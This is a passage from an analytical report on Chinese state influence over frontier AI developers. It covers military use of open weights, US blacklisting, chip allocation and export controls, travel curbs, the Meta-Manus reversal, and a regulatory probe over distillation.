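The tenders establish that parts of the PLA want to use these models, but not that DeepSeek or Alibaba helped. Both companies publish open weights, so an army engineer can copy the files to a server with no internet connection, train the model further on military manuals and use it. DeepSeek would receive no request, payment or record of use. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described a military chatbot they had built on weights from the American company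 Meta, whose licence forbade military use. Their use of the weights was not evidence that Meta worked for the PLA.

Private integrators, companies that assemble other people's software into a working system, have won contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, according to *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), an article from The Diplomat reposted by QOSHE. One private supplier it describes is an IT company in Shanxi with 266 employees. The PLA banned the company from bidding for a year over falsified documents. A company like this can install DeepSeek's model without the developer knowing.

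Proof of cooperation could include DeepSeek appearing as a bidder, its staff working on a military site, or the army having a model that the company never released. Cloud services are a clearer case than downloadable weights, because a cloud provider runs the customer's work on its own machines, can see who the customer is and can cut it off. Alibaba would be a military supplier in the ordinary sense if the PLA ran Qwen through an Alibaba cloud account in the PLA's name, but if the PLA ran a downloaded copy, Alibaba would have no more control than Meta had when Chinese military researchers used Llama.

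### American claims about DeepSeek

A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get restricted American chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) repeats the claim but gives no example of the support. "Supported" could mean that DeepSeek's engineers worked for the army, or equally that the army runs R1. The official may have had intelligence that settles the question, but readers outside the government have only the official's word, and Reuters could not reach DeepSeek for comment.

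The same report revealed that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek in 2025 to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. The department then held off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The committee's approval suggests that officials who had seen the file found the case against DeepSeek persuasive, but it does not show which part persuaded them, since the chip allegation alone might have been enough.

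### The Pentagon's list

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list after the section of the law that requires it. On 8 June 2026 it added 65 entities (17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries) and removed ten, according to the lawyers Slaughter and Smith (2026). The additions included Alibaba and Baidu. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, so the list now includes three of the five platforms. The full list has 188 companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026).

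A 1260H listing is not a sanction, and its effect was mainly reputational at first, but Congress has since attached penalties to it (WilmerHale, *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military*, 2026). The Pentagon may no longer contract with listed companies, and from 2027 it may not buy their products through third parties. It also may not deal with contractors whose lobbyists work for a listed company.

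The legal test covers companies that the Chinese military owns or controls, as well as "military-civil fusion contributors", which include companies with a research project under China's industry ministry. O'Keeffe writes that the Pentagon could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company that operates in the United States. John McEntee, a former White House official who lobbies for Tencent, says that by the same logic Ford and General Motors would be American military companies. Tencent pays him, but his comparison fairly describes how low the threshold is.

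The Pentagon gave little public evidence for listing the new companies. Alibaba says it is not a military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", and Baidu calls the suggestion "entirely baseless", according to Ynetnews' *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties*. Alibaba sued on 23 June, arguing that the Pentagon had listed it without substantial evidence or explanation, according to Dang's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist* (2026) in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

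Outside researchers have published more specific evidence than the Pentagon has. The CNAS brief cites reports that Baidu ran a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group on AI for command and control, and that Baidu and iFlytek helped organise a machine-reading contest for military intelligence. It also says Alibaba's cloud business apparently supported data centres for military-civil fusion projects. If that is right, Alibaba's denial is too broad. But these episodes are more than five years old, and in each case the company may have been seeking government business.

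In October Alibaba won a preliminary injunction that stops the US government from enforcing the lobbying rule against companies that share Alibaba's lobbyists. *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting* (The Business Times) reports that the judge did not rule on the listing itself. She first wants to examine the evidence the Pentagon relied on, according to *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (Fakti, 2026). Her review may be outsiders' best chance to learn what the US government knows about a frontier developer's military work. In 2021 Xiaomi sued to get off an earlier version of the list and won.

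Diplomacy also affects which companies are on the list. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a version that left out two Chinese memory-chip makers, then withdrew it within minutes after a White House official objected. The June version was much the same but restored the chip makers. Nothing the two companies did for the PLA in those four months explains the change, so whether a company is on the list is poor evidence of how closely it works with the PLA.

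The public records show weak steering of the frontier developers at most, because the PLA is a customer and the contracts it offers are small compared with these companies' other business. The records contain no sign that the army allocates the developers' resources or commands their research. American laboratories also take defence contracts, so even proof that DeepSeek had sold to the PLA would not show who decides what DeepSeek works on.

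## Who owns and allocates the chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks. Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones, and the US and Chinese governments both restrict which chips they may buy. If the Party-state allocates any resource among developers, it is most likely to be chips.

### How much computing power China has

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most developers prefer for training, and Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative. To add up different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. The conversion ignores memory and software, so it can mislead. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market after Washington banned stronger chips, counts as only 15% of an H100, but it may be better than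 the H100 at answering users' requests, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part study by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that China's share of the world's AI supercomputing power was about 20% in 2019, 40% at the start of 2022 and 15% in March 2025, when the United States had 75%. The 2022 peak is uncertain because the data for those years were thin. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds, since researchers can count only the systems they can verify.

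Newer estimates count chips instead of supercomputers, and they differ mostly in which chips they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers only legal purchases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a page of its findings, gives a later estimate based on customs and production records. ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, added smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress figures are from October 2026, as reported by the Russian technology site ServerNews.

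| Estimate | What it counts | China's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers bought legally | Just over 5% of the world total |
| Epoch AI, since 2022 | New chips that ended up in China, including Chinese ones | About 10% of the world total |
| ChinaTalk | Legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips, plus power rented abroad | 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) |
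| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | The same four sources | 4.6 million H100-equivalents |

ChinaTalk's range is wide because only the legal purchases are well documented. They total about 460,000 H100-equivalents, based on company filings. The newsletter used a simulation to estimate smuggling in 2025, which gave a median of 312,000. A second author estimated from demand that China needs about 558,000 H100-equivalents to answer users' requests and train its models. He assumed that a fifth of all installed chips are working at any moment, which also gives a total of 2.8 million.

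The match is weak evidence because the second author put the share of chips in use at 10% to 30%, which implies a total of 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

Smuggled and rented chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI estimates, mainly from indictments and press reports, that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. For rented power, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post based on Epoch AI's data, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million for the amount Chinese companies might be using. The Institute for Progress's estimate is 1 million, near the bottom of that range.

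The American lead is therefore about seven to sixteen times, depending on the measure. The lower figure compares shares of all chips supplied since 2022, of which the United States received 72%. The higher figure is the Institute for Progress's estimate for training alone. The lead has also been growing. The American share of new computing power reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data.

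### Who holds it

No public dataset divides China's chips among its companies and state bodies. Epoch AI puts all Chinese buyers in one category and leaves the breakdown for later work. The internet platforms probably hold the most, since they spend the most. The commentator Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that Goldman Sachs projected Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would together invest about $102 billion in 2026, compared with $764 billion for five American companies.

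Nobody has published a credible figure for the share of China's computing power available to ByteDance, which may well be the largest user. There is a reasonably good estimate for one Chinese site, a data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images, rooftop cooling equipment and company disclosures that the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, four times as many as in the spring. That is between 2% and 3% of the Chinese total, and 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

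The independents have much less. Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek had the equivalent of roughly 20,000 H100s, much of it added in the previous two months (Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*). OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. That is about 85 times DeepSeek's stock and more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

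The state's own share is the least documented. The state telecoms rent out computing power, cities have built computing centres, and publicly funded laboratories have their own clusters, but the published figures are mostly counts of buildings. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) lists 14 national supercomputing centres, 633 large data centres and 60 "intelligent computing" centres in 2023. These counts are a very poor measure of how many AI chips the centres hold, because a large data centre can be full of ordinary servers.

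### The national network and local subsidies

"East Data, West Computing" is a programme the planning ministry began in 2022 to move data processing from the crowded eastern cities to inland provinces with cheap land and power. Horinger is in one of its hubs. Its target was to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaflops by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). That figure includes ordinary servers as well as AI chips and is measured in 32-bit arithmetic, so it cannot be converted into H100-equivalents.

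In December 2025 China also switched on a test network that links sites in 40 cities with some 55,000 kilometres of optical fibre. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, repeats the claim that the linked sites reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. If that held for training a large model, the state could pool many small clusters into a frontier one. There is good reason to doubt it, because chips exchange updates constantly during training and one slow machine can hold up thousands of others.

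Cities also issue vouchers that cover part of a company's bill for renting chips. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these computing vouchers in July 2025, along with smaller sums for using models and buying training data. At a rental price of about $2 an hour per chip, that would pay for fewer than 5,000 H100s for a year, and the city meant it for many companies. The vouchers are useful to a start-up but would make little difference to a frontier developer.

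The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by as much as half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, and that centres with foreign chips did not qualify. Older Chinese chips need far more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so the subsidy removes one reason to prefer Nvidia. It steers companies toward Chinese chips without forbidding foreign ones, which they can still buy if they pay full price for power.

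Local enthusiasm has also produced waste. After ChatGPT appeared, local governments and investors built computing centres before they had customers, often in places or sizes that did not match demand. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review relayed Chinese press reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle. That figure is rough, and demand has risen a great deal since.

Beijing cannot simply hand a favoured laboratory the idle chips spread across a dozen provinces. Chinese chipmakers use different software, connections and number formats, and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several makers' chips. A state can therefore own a lot of computing power without having a single cluster that a frontier developer would want. The data centres that hold these chips can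 still run experiments and serve users, which frees better clusters for training.

### Permission to buy American chips

Beijing's control over imports is much more direct. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, which Washington had only just allowed the company to sell again. State media then called the chip unsafe and outdated, and Beijing blocked its import. Two people told Reuters that regulators had also instructed new data-centre projects that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips (cited in Heffernan, 2026, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*).

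The H200 is a stronger test because Chinese companies badly wanted it. It is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. President Trump approved its export in December 2025 in return for 25% of each sale, and Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million, but Chinese customs would not let the chips in. MPost's *China Clears Major Tech Firms To Buy Over 400K Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that officials advised companies to buy advanced foreign chips only when necessary and discussed making them buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with each H200.

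In late January 2026 Beijing allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 Nvidia H200 chips between them. One source told Reuters that the conditions were so restrictive that the companies were not turning the approvals into orders (The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*). By late April no H200 had reached China. In July officials were considering allowing purchases of about 200,000, less than half of what companies had asked for, with DeepSeek on the shortlist, according to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026).

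What arrived was far smaller. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in the summer, a figure that Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, takes from the Financial Times. The planning ministry approves each purchase individually. Most of what each company's American licence allows, up to 100,000 chips, has to stay outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong (Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The two deliveries come to about 5% of the 400,000 approved in January. (Tom's Hardware says 2.5%, which fits only one of them.)

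*Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports analysts' view that Beijing wanted to ease the training bottleneck temporarily without giving up on self-sufficiency. Tom's Hardware goes further and suggests that officials calibrated the figure of 10,000 so that the best laboratories could keep training while Chinese chipmakers kept the rest of the market. That may be right, but no official has explained the figure, and such a round number could also be a compromise.

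Twenty thousand H200s are less than half a percent of the Institute for Progress's total for China. They matter more for training, where Nvidia's advantage is greatest. A cluster of 10,000 is comparable to those that trained models of GPT-4's generation, and would have increased DeepSeek's May holdings by half. For a company of DeepSeek's size, the planning ministry's decision could determine whether it trains a large model this year or next.

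The market has moved the way Beijing wanted. The research firm Bernstein puts Nvidia's share of China's AI chip sales at 66% in 2024 and projects 8% for 2026. It is hard to say how much of this Beijing caused, because Washington banned the H20 for part of 2025 and still bans Nvidia's best chips.

### Who gets Huawei's chips

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output for now. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei could smuggle in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Huawei also depends on SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry. CNAS estimates that only about a quarter of SMIC's most advanced chips are usable.

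The best account of how customers share this output is a leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors on 20 May 2026. According to the transcript, he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000, about 2% of the roughly 750,000 Huawei could make that year. He expected the shortage to last around three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed the document. But it paused its fundraising soon after the leak, and Bloomberg reported that Liang was frustrated that confidential discussions had become public, which would be hard to explain if the transcript were fake.

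According to reports of the transcript, DeepSeek received an "allocation". The word does not by itself show that the state assigned the chips, because chip sellers also use it when they ration customers in a shortage. No published account names an official who decided how many chips DeepSeek would get. Other evidence suggests ordinary competition for scarce chips. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba asked Huawei directly for more chips, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. They would have had little reason to do so if a ministry had already divided the supply.

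DeepSeek's position then improved quickly. By September it was reportedly ordering 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, for about $2.56 billion, for a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), relaying a Taiwanese outlet). Officials may have moved the company up the queue, but a simpler explanation is that DeepSeek could afford the chips, which would take a little over a third of the money it raised in June. Because chips are scarce, DeepSeek may also receive far fewer than it ordered, or receive them late.

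Public records do not show whether the state directs Huawei's output. The state could easily do so, because Huawei depends on state goodwill for much of its business and state bodies are SMIC's largest shareholders. Instructions given by phone would leave no trace in tenders or company registers.

### DeepSeek's move to Ascend

The best-known claim that the state told a developer which chips to use concerns DeepSeek's R2, the planned successor to R1. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after R1 came out. According to the report, training on Ascend failed repeatedly, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference (running the finished model to answer users).

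Later articles often repeat the story of the failures without giving its source, and some, like the one in Tom's Hardware, leave out the official pressure. The original report's word, "encouraged," could mean a firm instruction phrased politely or a remark at a meeting. Whatever officials said, DeepSeek was able to return to Nvidia when the chips didn't work, and no one has reported a punishment, whereas a company under state command would have had to ask first.

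DeepSeek has since moved towards Huawei in stages. It said it had optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. Pretraining needs the most computation, while much of the later training consists of having the model produce answers and scoring them. Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Ascend chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's user requests and much of the later training, but he finds no proof that they did the pretraining.

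DeepSeek switched inference to Ascend chips before training because the performance gap is smaller for inference. By Cunningham's estimates, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does the inference work of three to five Ascend chips, but the training work of eight to ten. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* also describes Chinese software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Switching inference first would make sense whether DeepSeek was trying to satisfy officials or couldn't get enough Nvidia chips.

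DeepSeek seems to be moving pretraining to Chinese chips next. Liang told investors that training on Chinese chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run models on Ascend, which will make the switch easier for its competitors too (Chu 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*).

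Meituan's June model is evidence that a large training run on Chinese chips is possible. The company says the model has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham found the claim consistent. Only about 3% of the parameters are active at a time, so training took roughly 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the draft export catalogue. Fifty thousand older Ascend-class chips could do that in about 33 days. Outsiders cannot verify Meituan's account, and the model is well below the frontier.

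Matching Kimi K3 would be harder. Cunningham estimates that a pretraining run of that size would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, compared with five days on the same number of GB300s. The final run may also be a fifth or less of all the computing a project uses, because researchers first test many designs and smaller versions. A laboratory therefore needs priority on a large cluster for most of a year. It can give itself that priority if it owns the chips, but if they belong to Huawei, a state telecom or a city, the owner can put another customer first.

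### The American rule on rented chips

Until late 2026, Chinese developers could avoid both governments' chip controls by renting chips abroad. A company in Beijing could train on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing them, so it didn't need approval from China's planning ministry, and American export controls covered shipping chips but not using them remotely. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA, the American government's broadcaster, that Moonshot and Alibaba relied on this most.

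A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 cuts off much of Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by splitting its work between them. The limit is about 750 H100s or H200s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)), which is too few to train a frontier model.

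The rule also covers intermediaries, including customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Some operators that already serve Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027. The Commerce Department will decide case by case and could still approve many requests.

Reuters reported on 26 November that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due that month, was behind schedule. One source said the new restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The restrictions had been in force for only a week, so they can hardly explain the whole delay. American companies were also blocking distillation, which developers use for the quick updates between big models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution therefore expects the blocking to hurt sooner than the restrictions. A person familiar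 with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power.

### Why scarcity favours officials

Before the rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that China's computing power would grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million of that rented abroad. If Washington enforces the rule strictly, China could lose up to a third of the expected total. Developers would have to replace any lost capacity with chips available only through channels the Party-state influences. H200s need the planning ministry's approval, Ascend chips come from Huawei, and platforms that design their own chips, as Alibaba does, still need a foundry, most obviously SMIC. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that Chinese laboratories will increasingly have to rely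 on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

When chips are plentiful, a company that is refused a permit for one purchase loses some time and money and buys something else. When every developer wants ten times what it can get, each approval for one company uses up chips that its rivals also asked for, so an official enforcing an import rule ends up choosing between laboratories. By making chips scarcer, American export controls therefore give Beijing more power over companies that Washington already suspects of taking its orders. Supporters of the controls can answer that Chinese developers with fewer chips are less of a threat whoever runs them. Accepting more state control in exchange for weaker developers is reasonable in a race of months, but less so over a takeoff lasting years, in which Beijing would have time to use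 the power.

The control the state gains from the chip shortage also has limits. Sellers can ration chips by price, in which case the platforms get them because they have the cash, whatever officials prefer. China has electricity to spare, so the state cannot add much pressure by withholding it. The shortage should ease if Huawei's output grows, though on Epoch AI's forecasts that will take years.

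The evidence shows more state control through chips than through laws, censorship or shareholdings, but the degree varies. The state steers companies' chip choices with power discounts, vouchers and advice against Nvidia, and it exercised a veto when it blocked the H20. The planning ministry allocates H200s by deciding which companies get them and how many, but so far these approvals cover only a tiny part of the country's computing power. Nobody has shown that officials divide Huawei's output in the same way. If they do, or begin to as rented chips disappear, the Party-state would decide how many chips most of its frontier developers get.

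## Reported interventions in individual companies

Besides import permits and power discounts, which apply to many companies at once, Chinese officials have intervened in individual companies over a share sale, a takeover, a trip abroad or a data leak. Reporters have described enough of these interventions since 2020 to compare them, though most accounts rely on anonymous sources.

### Ant Group and the platform campaign

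Ant, Alibaba's payments and lending affiliate, planned to begin trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 after raising at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech and accused the country's banks of thinking like pawnshops. On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators summoned him and Ant's top executives. The same day, officials published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant was funding about 2%. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing there, citing the changed rules, and Ant then called off the Hong Kong listing.

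The regulators had a legitimate reason to act, since Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans and left nearly all the risk with the banks. But they had known that for years and acted nine days after the speech. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed officials, that Xi Jinping had made the decision himself.

Over the next two years regulators acted against other companies in the industry. The CAC opened a review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York in 2021, ordered Chinese app stores to remove its app, and fined it 8 billion yuan a year later. Other officials banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and limited children to three hours of online games a week. The central bank told Ant to reorganise as a financial holding company under its supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, reducing his share of the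 votes from more than 50% to about 6%.

Alibaba's American-listed shares lost about 80% of their value between October 2020 and October 2022. Ant was worth more than $300 billion at its listing price, but valued itself at about $79 billion when it bought back shares in July 2023. The campaign cannot explain all of these declines, because American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, Chinese cities were in lockdown, and the US government was threatening to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges.

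The campaign wound down as the economy weakened. In April 2022 the Politburo promised to support the platforms. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan and announced that most of the problems at the platforms' financial businesses had been fixed. Ma and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek both attended Xi's meeting with leading entrepreneurs in February 2025.

### DeepSeek's passports and investors

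A month after that meeting, Osawa and Liu reported in The Information article *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* that DeepSeek's executives had restricted foreign travel for some of the staff who develop its models, according to three people familiar with the company. Two other people said that Zhejiang's provincial government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders.

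In the original account, the company limited the travel and the province screened the investors. Later versions mixed up these roles. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says that staff had to surrender their passports and that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had decided this. The Indian broadcaster NDTV says that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, holds the passports. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* opens by saying that the Chinese government confiscated them, but two sentences later says that High-Flyer did.

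DeepSeek had its own reasons to keep people at home. It employed about 130 people, and American companies could offer any of them many times their salary. It also had reason to think officials would approve. The Wall Street Journal reported at the start of that month that the authorities were telling leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. As The Decoder summarises it, officials feared that experts would leak information, that American companies would buy valuable technology, or that Washington would detain an executive to use as leverage. My best guess would be

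 that the company made the rule itself, knowing what officials wanted, which would be steering. No account names a legal basis for either measure. China's Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport unlawfully, so an employer that collects them presumably needs either its staff's consent or official cover.

The effect of the investor screening is just as hard to judge. DeepSeek took no outside money for another year, but Liang did not appear to want any, and when he changed his mind he set the terms himself.

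### Travel approval across the industry

By May 2026, government agencies had begun requiring certain AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before going abroad, Bloomberg reported. The report, carried by the Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, says the requirement covers founders, researchers and executives, whom officials chose for their importance to the country rather than for their rank or employer. The number affected is unknown. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

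China has long required nuclear scientists, prominent academics and the heads of state-owned enterprises to get approval for travel, but not the employees of private companies. Some private-sector AI engineers already had to report their travel plans but did not always need permission. Over about a year, officials went from requiring notice of trips to advising against them, and then to requiring approval.

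Bloomberg reported on 28 September, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, that the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives now also needed approval even for short trips. The report does not specify whether the rule covers the families of everyone on the list. People familiar with the plans expected the list to grow.

New State Council rules on leaving and entering the country had taken effect on 15 September. They allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving if they break export-control or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The rules cover an engineer who has smuggled out model weights, but it is less clear that they cover one who has done nothing wrong, let alone her husband. The 2012 law on exit and entry fits better because it lets central government departments stop anyone whose departure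 might endanger national security. Neither text explains how the authorities add people to the list or remove them.

Travel controls can also backfire. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious engineers may now go abroad earlier in their careers, before they are considered important enough to be listed. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, told Information Age that China had done well at attracting talent home, "but it now seems these might be one way journeys".

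Researchers who are kept in China can still choose among Chinese employers. Luo Fuli, for example, helped build one of DeepSeek's earlier models and went on to lead Xiaomi's MiMo team. Nobody has reported officials assigning a researcher to a laboratory or stopping one from leaving for a domestic rival.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is the only AI company in this section in which officials publicly announced and carried out an intervention. It makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks with little supervision, built largely on other companies' models. Its engineers started in Beijing in 2022. In mid-2025, after raising $75 million in a round led by the American venture firm Benchmark, the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. On 29 December 2025 it announced that it was joining Meta, for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

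The commerce ministry said on 8 January that it would assess whether the acquisition of Manus complied with Chinese rules on exports, data and investment. In March officials called the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report relayed by Quartz (2026). On 27 April the planning ministry's office for foreign investment security reviews prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. The official announcement, as reported in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is one sentence long and gives no reasons.

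The ban on Meta's takeover of Manus has a clearer legal basis than any other AI case. According to an analysis published by Chambers, a legal directory, the security review rules are the only ones the authorities are confirmed to have applied. Under the 2021 review measures, the security review office can prohibit an investment that affects national security and, if the deal has already closed, require the parties to restore the situation that existed before it. The Foreign Investment Law makes such a decision final, with no appeal to a court or a higher agency. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), written by a partner at a Beijing law firm, describes the ban as probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under those measures.

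Meta is American and the company it bought was Singaporean, so the basis for Beijing's claim to jurisdiction is not obvious. In Chambers' reconstruction, the claim rests on the law's definition of foreign investment, which includes investing in China "indirectly". The announcement also refers to the Manus "project" rather than to shares in a particular company, which lets the office treat the Beijing engineers, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one matter. The reconstruction is plausible, but the office has never confirmed it. If it is right, founders cannot tell in advance how much past activity in China would subject a foreign company to review.

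Enforcing the order was probably simpler than justifying it legally, because the founders were in China and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that undoing a completed deal was hard and that the order was mostly a warning and a bargaining chip before a summit with President Trump, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Undoing the deal proved easier than the source suggested. Meta cut Manus off from its internal data in June. Tencent and other original shareholders bought the company back, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026), and Manus deleted data that some users had generated since the sale. It resumed independent operations on 1 September.

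The founders kept their company and still lead it, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. In October it raised more than $500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, two investment firms with deep roots in China. Benchmark is not among the named investors. Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026) mentions earlier reports of a valuation near $4 billion, which Manus has not confirmed. If that is right, the founders did not lose a fortune when they were forced to reverse the sale. Manus had closed its Chinese service before the sale and is now hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market. It may have been ordered to do so, or it may have concluded that its future depends on Beijing's goodwill.

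In late April, the planning ministry and other agencies told leading developers, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, not to accept American money in new funding rounds without clearance, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. No published rule requires such clearance.

### The internet regulator's inquiry

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a 154-page report accusing seven Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models by relaying their own customers' requests to Claude through fraudulent accounts and collecting the answers as training data. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at roughly 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of them, Moonshot for about 23 million and DeepSeek for more than 12.1 million, all within 14 days in July.

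The CAC summoned all seven companies within twelve days, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which relied on unnamed sources. The CAC then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot and sent officials to their offices to interview executives and staff. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* reports Beijing feared the two companies had passed sensitive military, police and corporate information to the United States, possibly in breach of the data security laws.

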